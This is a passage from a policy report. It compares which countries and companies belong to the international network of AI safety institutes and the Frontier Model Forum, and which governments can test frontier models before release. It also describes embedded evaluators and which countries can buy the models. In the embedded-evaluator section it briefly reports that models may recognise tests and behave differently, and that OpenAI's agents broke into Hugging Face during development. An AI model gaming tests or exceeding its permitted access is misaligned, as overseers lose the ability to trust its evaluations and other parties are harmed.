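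Less is known about **Brazil**. Kore and Dhawan include it in a "second wave" of countries where institutes were emerging, and the Centre for Communication Governance covers it in the same survey as Kenya. Neither shows that a Brazilian institute was working when the Network began. The second wave also includes Germany and Israel, which have no seats of their own either, so the countries outside the Network are not all poor.

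**China's** absence is different because it has an obvious political cause. Adan and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that China had no official national institute, but they found several organisations doing similar work. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab had built a widely used evaluation platform and a safety benchmark that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank within a government ministry, ran tests on its own platform.

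China could therefore have sent people with relevant skills. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to include the Chinese government, and noted that the United States had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. They suggested that Chinese researchers or university centres could take part as observers if full membership was unacceptable. Raimondo had hinted at inviting Chinese scientists to San Francisco. CAISI's aim of countering "authoritarian influence" now makes even a limited role seem less likely.

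The Network's statements do not mention talks with India, Brazil or China about joining. That is weak evidence that no talks took place, because governments often hold them in private. One of the three countries may have asked to join and got no answer, or may have turned down an invitation.

Some countries have meanwhile joined or created other groups. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation whose aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO has nearly three times as many founding members as the Network, but its remit is much wider than testing, so it isn't a direct substitute.

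Aneja's network works on a subject closer to the Network's, but its founding partners are research and civil society organisations, not governments. They plan to build tests for multilingual AI, a classification of gender-related harms, and evaluations of AI tools used in health care. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

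### The think tanks' advice on membership

Before the Network first met, CSIS discussed its membership, as did Adan and colleagues, who published through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Both wanted the Network to grow but worried that growth would slow it down.

CSIS argued that the Network should be open to more countries, because AI risks cross borders and developing countries might notice dangers that existing members had missed. But it wanted applicants to show a minimum level of expertise and capacity before joining. Countries below that level could work with the Network through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20. Under the CSIS proposal, members that contributed more money, staff and expertise would get more say, which CSIS expected to favour the United States and the United Kingdom.

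Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership:

| Tier | Who would qualify | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups and use some resources, without a vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Advise on particular projects |

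A small secretariat would run the Network, with permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes and temporary ones for other core members. Shared funding could pay for members that couldn't afford to take part. Adan and colleagues also mentioned that a regional institute could represent many countries, saving each the cost of building its own. In 2026, Orembo proposed a similar institute for Africa that would operate through the African Union. The Network can accommodate a regional member, since the EU already has a seat.

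A strict capacity test would probably have excluded Kenya, the only member that isn't a high-income country. Under the tiers, Kenya would most likely have been an associate without a vote. The tiers would also have created places for India, Brazil and perhaps some Chinese institutions, making the network larger but leaving fewer members with equal standing.

The members have not publicly adopted either plan. The official lists do not sort members into tiers, and no capacity test has been published. One country leads the work as coordinator, but this falls short of the shared secretariat that Adan and colleagues proposed. Industry and civil society groups attend meetings much as observers would, but they have no formal status.

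The Network has followed a course closer to the papers' advice on its work than to their advice on membership. CSIS had urged it to develop a common approach to testing and to meet about every six months. Adan and colleagues had recommended prioritizing evaluation and shared standards. The 2026 guidance on best practice fits both papers, and the meetings in San Diego and Seoul were about seven months apart. The members may well have reached the same conclusions without reading either paper. They have not yet acted on the suggestion the two papers most clearly agreed on, which was to let more countries in.

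## Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum's members are companies, not countries, so the only guide to national representation is where those companies are based. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have their headquarters in the United States. Unlike the Network, the Forum publishes its admission criteria, and none of them mentions nationality.

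The location of a member company's headquarters is only a rough guide to which countries contribute to the Forum's work. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is in London, so some of the Forum's technical input probably comes from Britain. But that gives the British government no say in what the Forum does.

### Four founders and two later members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023 with a joint announcement, which Google's *Frontier Model Forum* reproduces. They called on other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The dated announcements on the Forum's *Publications* page show no new members since.

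The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the six members but is undated. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director named the same six to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. That autumn the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes statements from five members but none from Meta, which is very weak evidence that Meta has left.

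The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations. Each member has one representative on the Forum's board, and most of the six representatives work on policy or public affairs. In October 2023 the Forum promised an advisory board to help guide its strategy (Reuters, 2023). The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names the company representatives but no advisory board, so it is unclear whether the Forum ever set one up.

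### What a company has to show

An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be most of a year behind the leader and still qualify. Models can be compared on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum chose a broad definition to bring in more companies that could contribute.

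Some Chinese developers probably pass this test. If they trail the leaders by less than a year, as Tom's Hardware estimated, a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 should beat anything in wide use a year before it. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea are harder to judge. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum described the requirement more loosely, as "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models", which more foreign companies could meet.

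To meet the safety criterion, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a process that assesses safety throughout a model's life and can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

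Foreign companies could meet much of this too. Cohere, Naver and the Emirati company G42 have published safety frameworks. It is less clear that Moonshot would qualify, since strong benchmark scores are no evidence of whether a company would hold back a dangerous model.

Finally, members must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and support its work financially for at least three years. Members' fees fund the Forum, but it doesn't publish them. It reported operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had paid equally in 2025, each would have paid about $500,000. The real shares may differ, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model could pay roughly that much.

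Politics is probably a bigger obstacle to Chinese developers joining than the written criteria. Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that state-linked attackers could then use the resulting AI against the United States. He also asked for clearer guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. If a Chinese company joined, the Forum would have to settle what export control law allows before sharing much with it.

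### Not admitted, or never applied?

No company based outside the United States belongs to the Forum. The membership page gives an email address for enquiries but doesn't list who has applied or whom the Forum has turned down, so it's unclear whether the Forum has rejected any non-US company. Mistral, Zhipu or Naver, for example, might have applied and failed, decided that membership wasn't worth the money, or never thought about it.

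Several American companies, including xAI, IBM and NVIDIA, are also not members. Nationality can't explain their absence, so it may not fully explain the absence of foreign companies either. The evidence supports saying that the Forum has admitted only American companies, but not that it excludes foreign ones.

### What members get

The main private benefit is information. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of it, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

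- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and who might be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

The agreement is voluntary, and sharing was at first limited to the Forum's members. By February 2026 they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The Forum said it would next try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. That could give a foreign developer the most useful part of membership without a seat. The Forum's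 list of announcements, which runs to the end of July 2026, mentions no results from the trial.

Governments are not party to the agreement. Meserole noted that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI. A government with no such channel has to rely on what the Forum publishes.

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published five technical reports and 18 shorter briefs, on subjects from measuring training compute to the security of AI agents. Anyone can read them, but members help decide what goes in them. One brief, from March 2025, proposes sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared with trusted expert networks, and private. A health ministry outside those networks would see only the public tier.

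Members were also working on thresholds while governments struggled to agree on theirs. The Forum published a brief on thresholds on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and hosted a side event there on safety frameworks. In May it published another brief, on what it called an emerging industry consensus on a threshold for biological risk. Neither brief binds governments or companies, but a country that wants to set its own thresholds will probably start from documents like these.

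The Forum directs its formal advice only to the US government. All five public comments on its publications page respond to requests from American agencies or the White House, and its one listed testimony was to Congress. In February 2024 it also became a founding member of the US safety institute's consortium.

### Who receives the AI Safety Fund's money?

The AI Safety Fund pays for outside research on frontier models. It began in October 2023 and has raised about $12 million from the Forum's four founders and philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn.

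An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the Fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the Fund directly since. Direct management gives Amazon and Meta some influence over the Fund through the Forum's board, even though the Forum does not list them as contributors. An association of AI developers also now manages grants for research into its members' products.

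The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients whom the Fund had approached. The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the 11, which sort by headquarters as follows:

| Country | Second-round grantees | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States | California Institute of Technology, FAR.AI, FutureHouse, Institute for Decentralized AI, Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, SecureBio, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 8 |
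| United Kingdom | Apollo Research, Faculty AI | 2 |
| Canada | University of Toronto | 1 |

None is in the Global South by either measure. The Forum does not publish where the unsuccessful applicants were based, so the table can't show whether researchers in poorer countries were rejected or didn't apply. The two rounds used about $9.2 million of the $12 million, leaving little to correct the imbalance. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects.

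### The Seoul commitments reached further

A wider group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Benjamin reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments* that the first 16 signatories included all six Forum members. Four more companies signed later.

| Headquarters | First 16 signatories | Signed later | Total |
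|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | 11 |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | None | 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | None | 1 |

Nine of the 20 companies that signed the pledge at Seoul have their headquarters outside the United States. Three of the nine are in China and two are in Group of 77 countries. The three Chinese companies are the only signatories from middle-income countries, and no company from India, Africa or Latin America signed. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, although Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed the companies' pledge.

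The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they measure the risks of their models. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not control or reduce its risks, according to AI Business (2024). These promises overlap heavily with the Forum's safety criterion, so a company that had kept them would have done much of the work needed to apply. But signing the Seoul commitments doesn't give a company access to the Forum's private information or a seat on its board.

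### What companies promised in New Delhi

In the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments of February 2026, companies instead agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks for performance in many languages. Digital Watch reported that Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission said "all models" had committed to both. That phrase is too vague for a count of companies by headquarters like the one for Seoul, though Microsoft was certainly among them.

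Singh was concerned that developers test most models mainly in English, while India alone has 22 official languages. At the same event, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that translated the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50. Natasha Crampton, who represents Microsoft on the Forum's board, raised the difficulty of extending careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages and sustaining it. Singh was still asking how to get companies to comply.

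The Forum published a brief on multilingual evaluation in July 2026, but it covers the Forum's usual subjects, weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Tests of that kind could catch a model that refuses a dangerous request in English and answers it in Swahili, but they wouldn't catch the mistake in Sibande's example.

### Is the industry regulating itself?

Critics can fairly describe the Forum as the industry overseeing itself. Frontier developers fund it, make up its board and help write its guidance on testing frontier models. Its published criteria cover how a company joins, but not how the Forum would later check on a member or remove one. In New Delhi, Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, said of AI companies in general that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

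The Forum responds that it exists to share knowledge. It has a policy against lobbying, requires members to support third-party evaluations, and publishes much of its work. It has also invited outside comments on its jailbreak scale until 21 December 2026. There is also a good practical case for companies sharing knowledge, because they find many flaws first and can warn each other faster than a government could.

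That addresses lobbying better than the conflict of interest. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policies, then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". The Forum runs one of the existing channels, so the advice suits its members, though it may also be right.

Three of the founders may now want something closer to real self-regulation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules and can fine or expel firms that break them, which the Forum has no published power to do. FINRA also answers to a US government agency, so a close copy would probably give other governments no formal role.

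## Which governments can test a frontier model before its release?

The British and American governments have both tested frontier models before release, but only because the developers agreed. The European Commission has stronger legal powers, but they mostly apply once a model is on the EU market. In September 2026, Britain lost some of its early access after the White House reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models first.

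### What pre-release access includes

Two institutes can both claim pre-release access to a model after doing very different work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, break access down into how far testers can get inside the model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They describe three depths of access to the model itself:

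- **Black-box**: testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box**: testers can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and can train it further on their own data.
- **White-box**: testers can see and alter the model's internal states, and can control how further training changes it.

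Seeing the probabilities helps most with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a black-box tester who asks 1,000 times still has a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing it. A grey-box tester can calculate the answer's probability directly.

Even black-box access can be much better than the public interface. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and can switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that block harmful prompts and answers. When the public version refuses a request, testers can't tell whether the model could have answered it. That matters because anyone who gets round the safeguards will get whatever answer the model can give. The public interface also limits how many requests a customer can send, which may leave testers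 with too few results for reliable statistics.

The time testers have with a model matters as much as the depth of their access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

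Information from the developer tells testers where to look. It can cover the training data, the tools and settings the model will run with, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without safety training and with filters off | Adds further training, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds full access to internal states and to the filters themselves |
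| Information | Basic facts about training data and settings, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal results | Adds detailed testing methods and tool settings | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A few days with the public version falls short of even Level 1. UK AISI and CAISI have had some of the access Level 2 requires, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their filters along with documented weaknesses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester with white-box access to a closed model, but they relied on public information, so developers may have allowed more access in private.

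Deeper access also creates more risk and work for the developer. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways to defeat the safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with measures such as temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements. That seems feasible with two or three trusted institutes but would be harder with thirty, so a developer has a reason to limit access to a few institutes even if no government asks it to.

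### What each government can compel

| Tester | Basis for testing | What it can compel | What it can't compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Nothing | Access to any model |
| CAISI and other US agencies | Agreements with developers, and a June 2026 executive order | Export licences, which can keep a model from foreign users | Testing, unless a statute provides for it |
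| European Commission | The AI Act, enforceable against these developers since 2 August 2026 | Information about models on the EU market, and access to them | Access to a model with no connection to the EU market |

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science and technology ministry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

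An American executive order directs federal agencies and can bind a private company only where the president already has the legal power to do so, such as through export control. The Commerce Department used that power for its June licensing order to Anthropic. To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The US government therefore seems to have gained more testing through export control, without a law requiring it.

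The European Commission comes closest to having a right to test. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, so it generally doesn't apply before release. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally can count as being on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. The Commission could therefore claim authority over some unreleased models, but it would first have to show that one of these conditions is met.

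By signing the Code of Practice, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM accepted that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't entitle any particular government to be one of those evaluators.

### Mythos Preview in April and May

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected partners through Project Glasswing. UK AISI tested the model and published its assessment the following week. AISI found a large advance in cyber capability but couldn't say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

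Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency declined to comment. The Commission's AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but Politico got no answer on whether the office had access to Mythos.

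Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. Even if it had, the Commission could not have enforced the relevant rules, because its powers over these developers would not begin for more than three months.

The Decoder puts more weight on expertise. UK AISI had over 100 technical staff, could pay more than standard government rates, and had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in all, but in autumn 2025 it was struggling to recruit and had not filled important leadership posts. This helps explain why a developer would go to UK AISI first, but it's a less convincing reason to refuse the BSI, a long-established technical agency that was already in talks.

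The gap widened in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) says UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one from a month earlier. The institute was therefore getting repeat access, which matters if a model can improve that much between versions. Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to Mythos and that OpenAI had offered the EU access to its latest model. Semafor did not report a completed test.

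Three Japanese banks also reportedly got access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The banks presumably used it to protect their own systems, not to evaluate the model for the public. But this suggests that a foreign country's access depended partly on its relations with the United States even before the June export order.

Woodward and Rogoyski record that governments also had preliminary results from the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 by 23 July, four days before Moonshot's target date for publishing the weights.

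### Mythos 5.1 and Astra in September

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. UK AISI did not get to test it before the launch, although similar American organisations did, according to a Financial Times report summarised by ITPro. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. At about the same time, OpenAI gave UK AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra, which a Cabinet Office spokesperson called OpenAI's "most powerful model".

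Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It also declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the FT story. A week earlier, the company had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

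UK AISI wrote in a letter published that month that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The letter, quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, attributes this to Anthropic. Anthropic had therefore not singled out Britain, but the letter doesn't explain why the company excluded everyone abroad.

Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later presented the request as fact, but Minval Politika describes the suspicion as unconfirmed, which is the safer reading.

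### The White House request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the story appeared.

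If the official was right, the policy may explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI tested Astra before its release, and a blanket policy should have applied to Astra too. American agencies may have finished testing Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before release, or officials may have applied the policy loosely. There is little evidence for either explanation, and Politico's sources were anonymous.

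UK AISI could presumably still use the public versions of the September models, like any other customer. But it would be testing them after launch and with the safeguards on, which makes a refusal hard to interpret.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the US government and developers, some at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland and others at the UN General Assembly.

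Narayan did not name all the models, and The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is therefore unclear whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction itself could have lasted longer. For Mythos 5.1, the gap had begun by 1 September.

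Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about permanence, but he was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. Britain had some advantages in the negotiations. NDTV Profit describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models. A country with a smaller institute and less influence in Washington would probably have found it harder to get the request withdrawn.

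### Who may serve as an embedded evaluator?

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator has access comparable to an employee's and can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and question staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version is not enough:

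- A model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release.
- The danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose during development, long before a final pre-release test would have taken place. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator and joined OpenAI's scheme seven weeks later. The example is still a good one, and it applies equally to government institutes that receive a model only shortly before launch.

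No law says who may do this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise and independence, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But the companies choose their own evaluators. By mid-November they had named these:

| Evaluator | Company | Work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with office space and access to internal systems |
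| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models and their safeguards |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months of work by six staff on whether models try to subvert human control |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
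| Transluce | OpenAI | Review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Accenture is the most disputed choice. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will fund its evaluation work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may be big enough not to count as dependent on Anthropic under Anthropic's own rule, but it would fail the letter's stricter test.

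Evaluators also differ in their right to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

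OpenAI lets assessors see some of the resources its researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. On the published terms, the critics are right that assessors have less access than an ordinary employee. Apollo Research's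 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work publicly, which should help readers judge how much weight to give the results.

None of the evaluators is a government body. Most are American, but Apollo and Faculty are British, though Faculty's parent company is headquartered in Ireland. Private organisations may now have more access to a model than UK AISI does, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri list American non-profits among the institute's growing competitors. They suggest the institute should rely less on pre-release testing and do more to support British testing firms and research on verification.

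A government without an institute could benefit from the public reports, which it can read without anyone's permission. But it will have no say in what the evaluators examine. If it is worried about how well the safeguards work in its own languages, for example, it will have to hope that an evaluator shares that worry.

### Does membership of the Network help?

A seat in the Network gives a country no right to test a frontier model. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI while UK AISI was the Network's coordinator. If no organisation outside the United States had the model, the other eight members didn't have it either. In April, Germany's agency had made more progress with Anthropic than any other national agency that spoke to Politico, although Germany has no seat of its own.

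Access has depended much more on a government's relationship with the developer than on membership and, since the summer, also on what the US government will allow. Membership may still help institutes work together once they have a model, but the joint test of Kimi K3 involved only the two members that already had the closest ties to American developers.

For Mythos 5.1, the letter also answers the question for the Global South, because it rules out any institute in Kenya, India or Brazil as a tester at the time of release. The evidence is weaker for other models. The reports on Mythos Preview and Astra don't mention a tester from any of the three countries, but they are mainly about Britain and the EU, so they could have left one out.

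Kenya is unlikely to test a frontier model before its release, since it apparently has no safety institute and its September declaration with Anthropic falls well short of an agreement to hand over an unreleased model. Singapore, the Network's other Group of 77 member, has an institute and is better placed to ask for an unreleased model.

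## Which countries can use the most capable models?

People in most countries can buy access to an American frontier model. OpenAI excludes eight UN member states, and Anthropic excludes 21. Access to the models best at finding and exploiting software flaws is much narrower. Anthropic had cleared only about 200 organisations to use its Mythos models by the end of June 2026, and all but one of the foreign countries known to have such an organisation are rich. Since that month, the US government has also influenced who gets these models.

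### Where OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve. Comparing those lists with the UN's 193 members gives the countries they exclude:

| Excluded by | UN members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela | 8 |
| Anthropic only | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | 13 |

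The countries given for Anthropic come from its page *Where can I access Claude?* as it stood in April 2026. Those for OpenAI come from two of its lists from June 2026, *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and a separate list for software developers. Both lists leave out the same eight countries.

The first group is mostly rivals of the United States and countries under heavy American sanctions. The second group is harder to explain. Its 13 countries include Ethiopia and DR Congo, which together have more than 200 million people. Many of the 13 have had recent wars or coups, but OpenAI serves all of them, so American law evidently doesn't completely forbid serving them. Anthropic attributes its regional limits in general to "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

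All 13 belong to the Group of 77, but Anthropic serves about 115 of that group's 134 members and OpenAI about 128. The Global South is therefore far better represented among countries where people can buy a frontier model than among the Network's members.

People in excluded countries may find ways around the lists, but OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts used from unsupported places. Paying with a card from an unsupported country also leads to a block, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

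Anthropic restricts access based on ownership as well as location. In September 2025 it extended its ban to companies that operate in a supported country but belong to firms from an unsupported one (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). A Chinese company can't get round the ban by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. The rule also affects Singapore, since some companies there can't buy what other companies there can.

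Price is a barrier almost everywhere else. Anthropic offers a free version and varies the monthly price of its basic paid plan by region. Such a plan has usually cost $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. That is about a fifth of average annual income in a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income group, so most people there could afford it only with a very large regional discount. Companies and governments usually pay by the amount of text a model processes, which suits occasional use better but is expensive for a public service with millions of users.

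### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself and the non-profit Linux Foundation. The other ten were American companies:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft;
- Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA;
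- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks;
- the bank JPMorganChase.

More than 40 other organisations got the model, but Anthropic didn't name them at the launch. The three Japanese banks reportedly got access later that spring.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each must first meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic again didn't publish a list, but Business Today (2026), citing a Financial Times report, named 14 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

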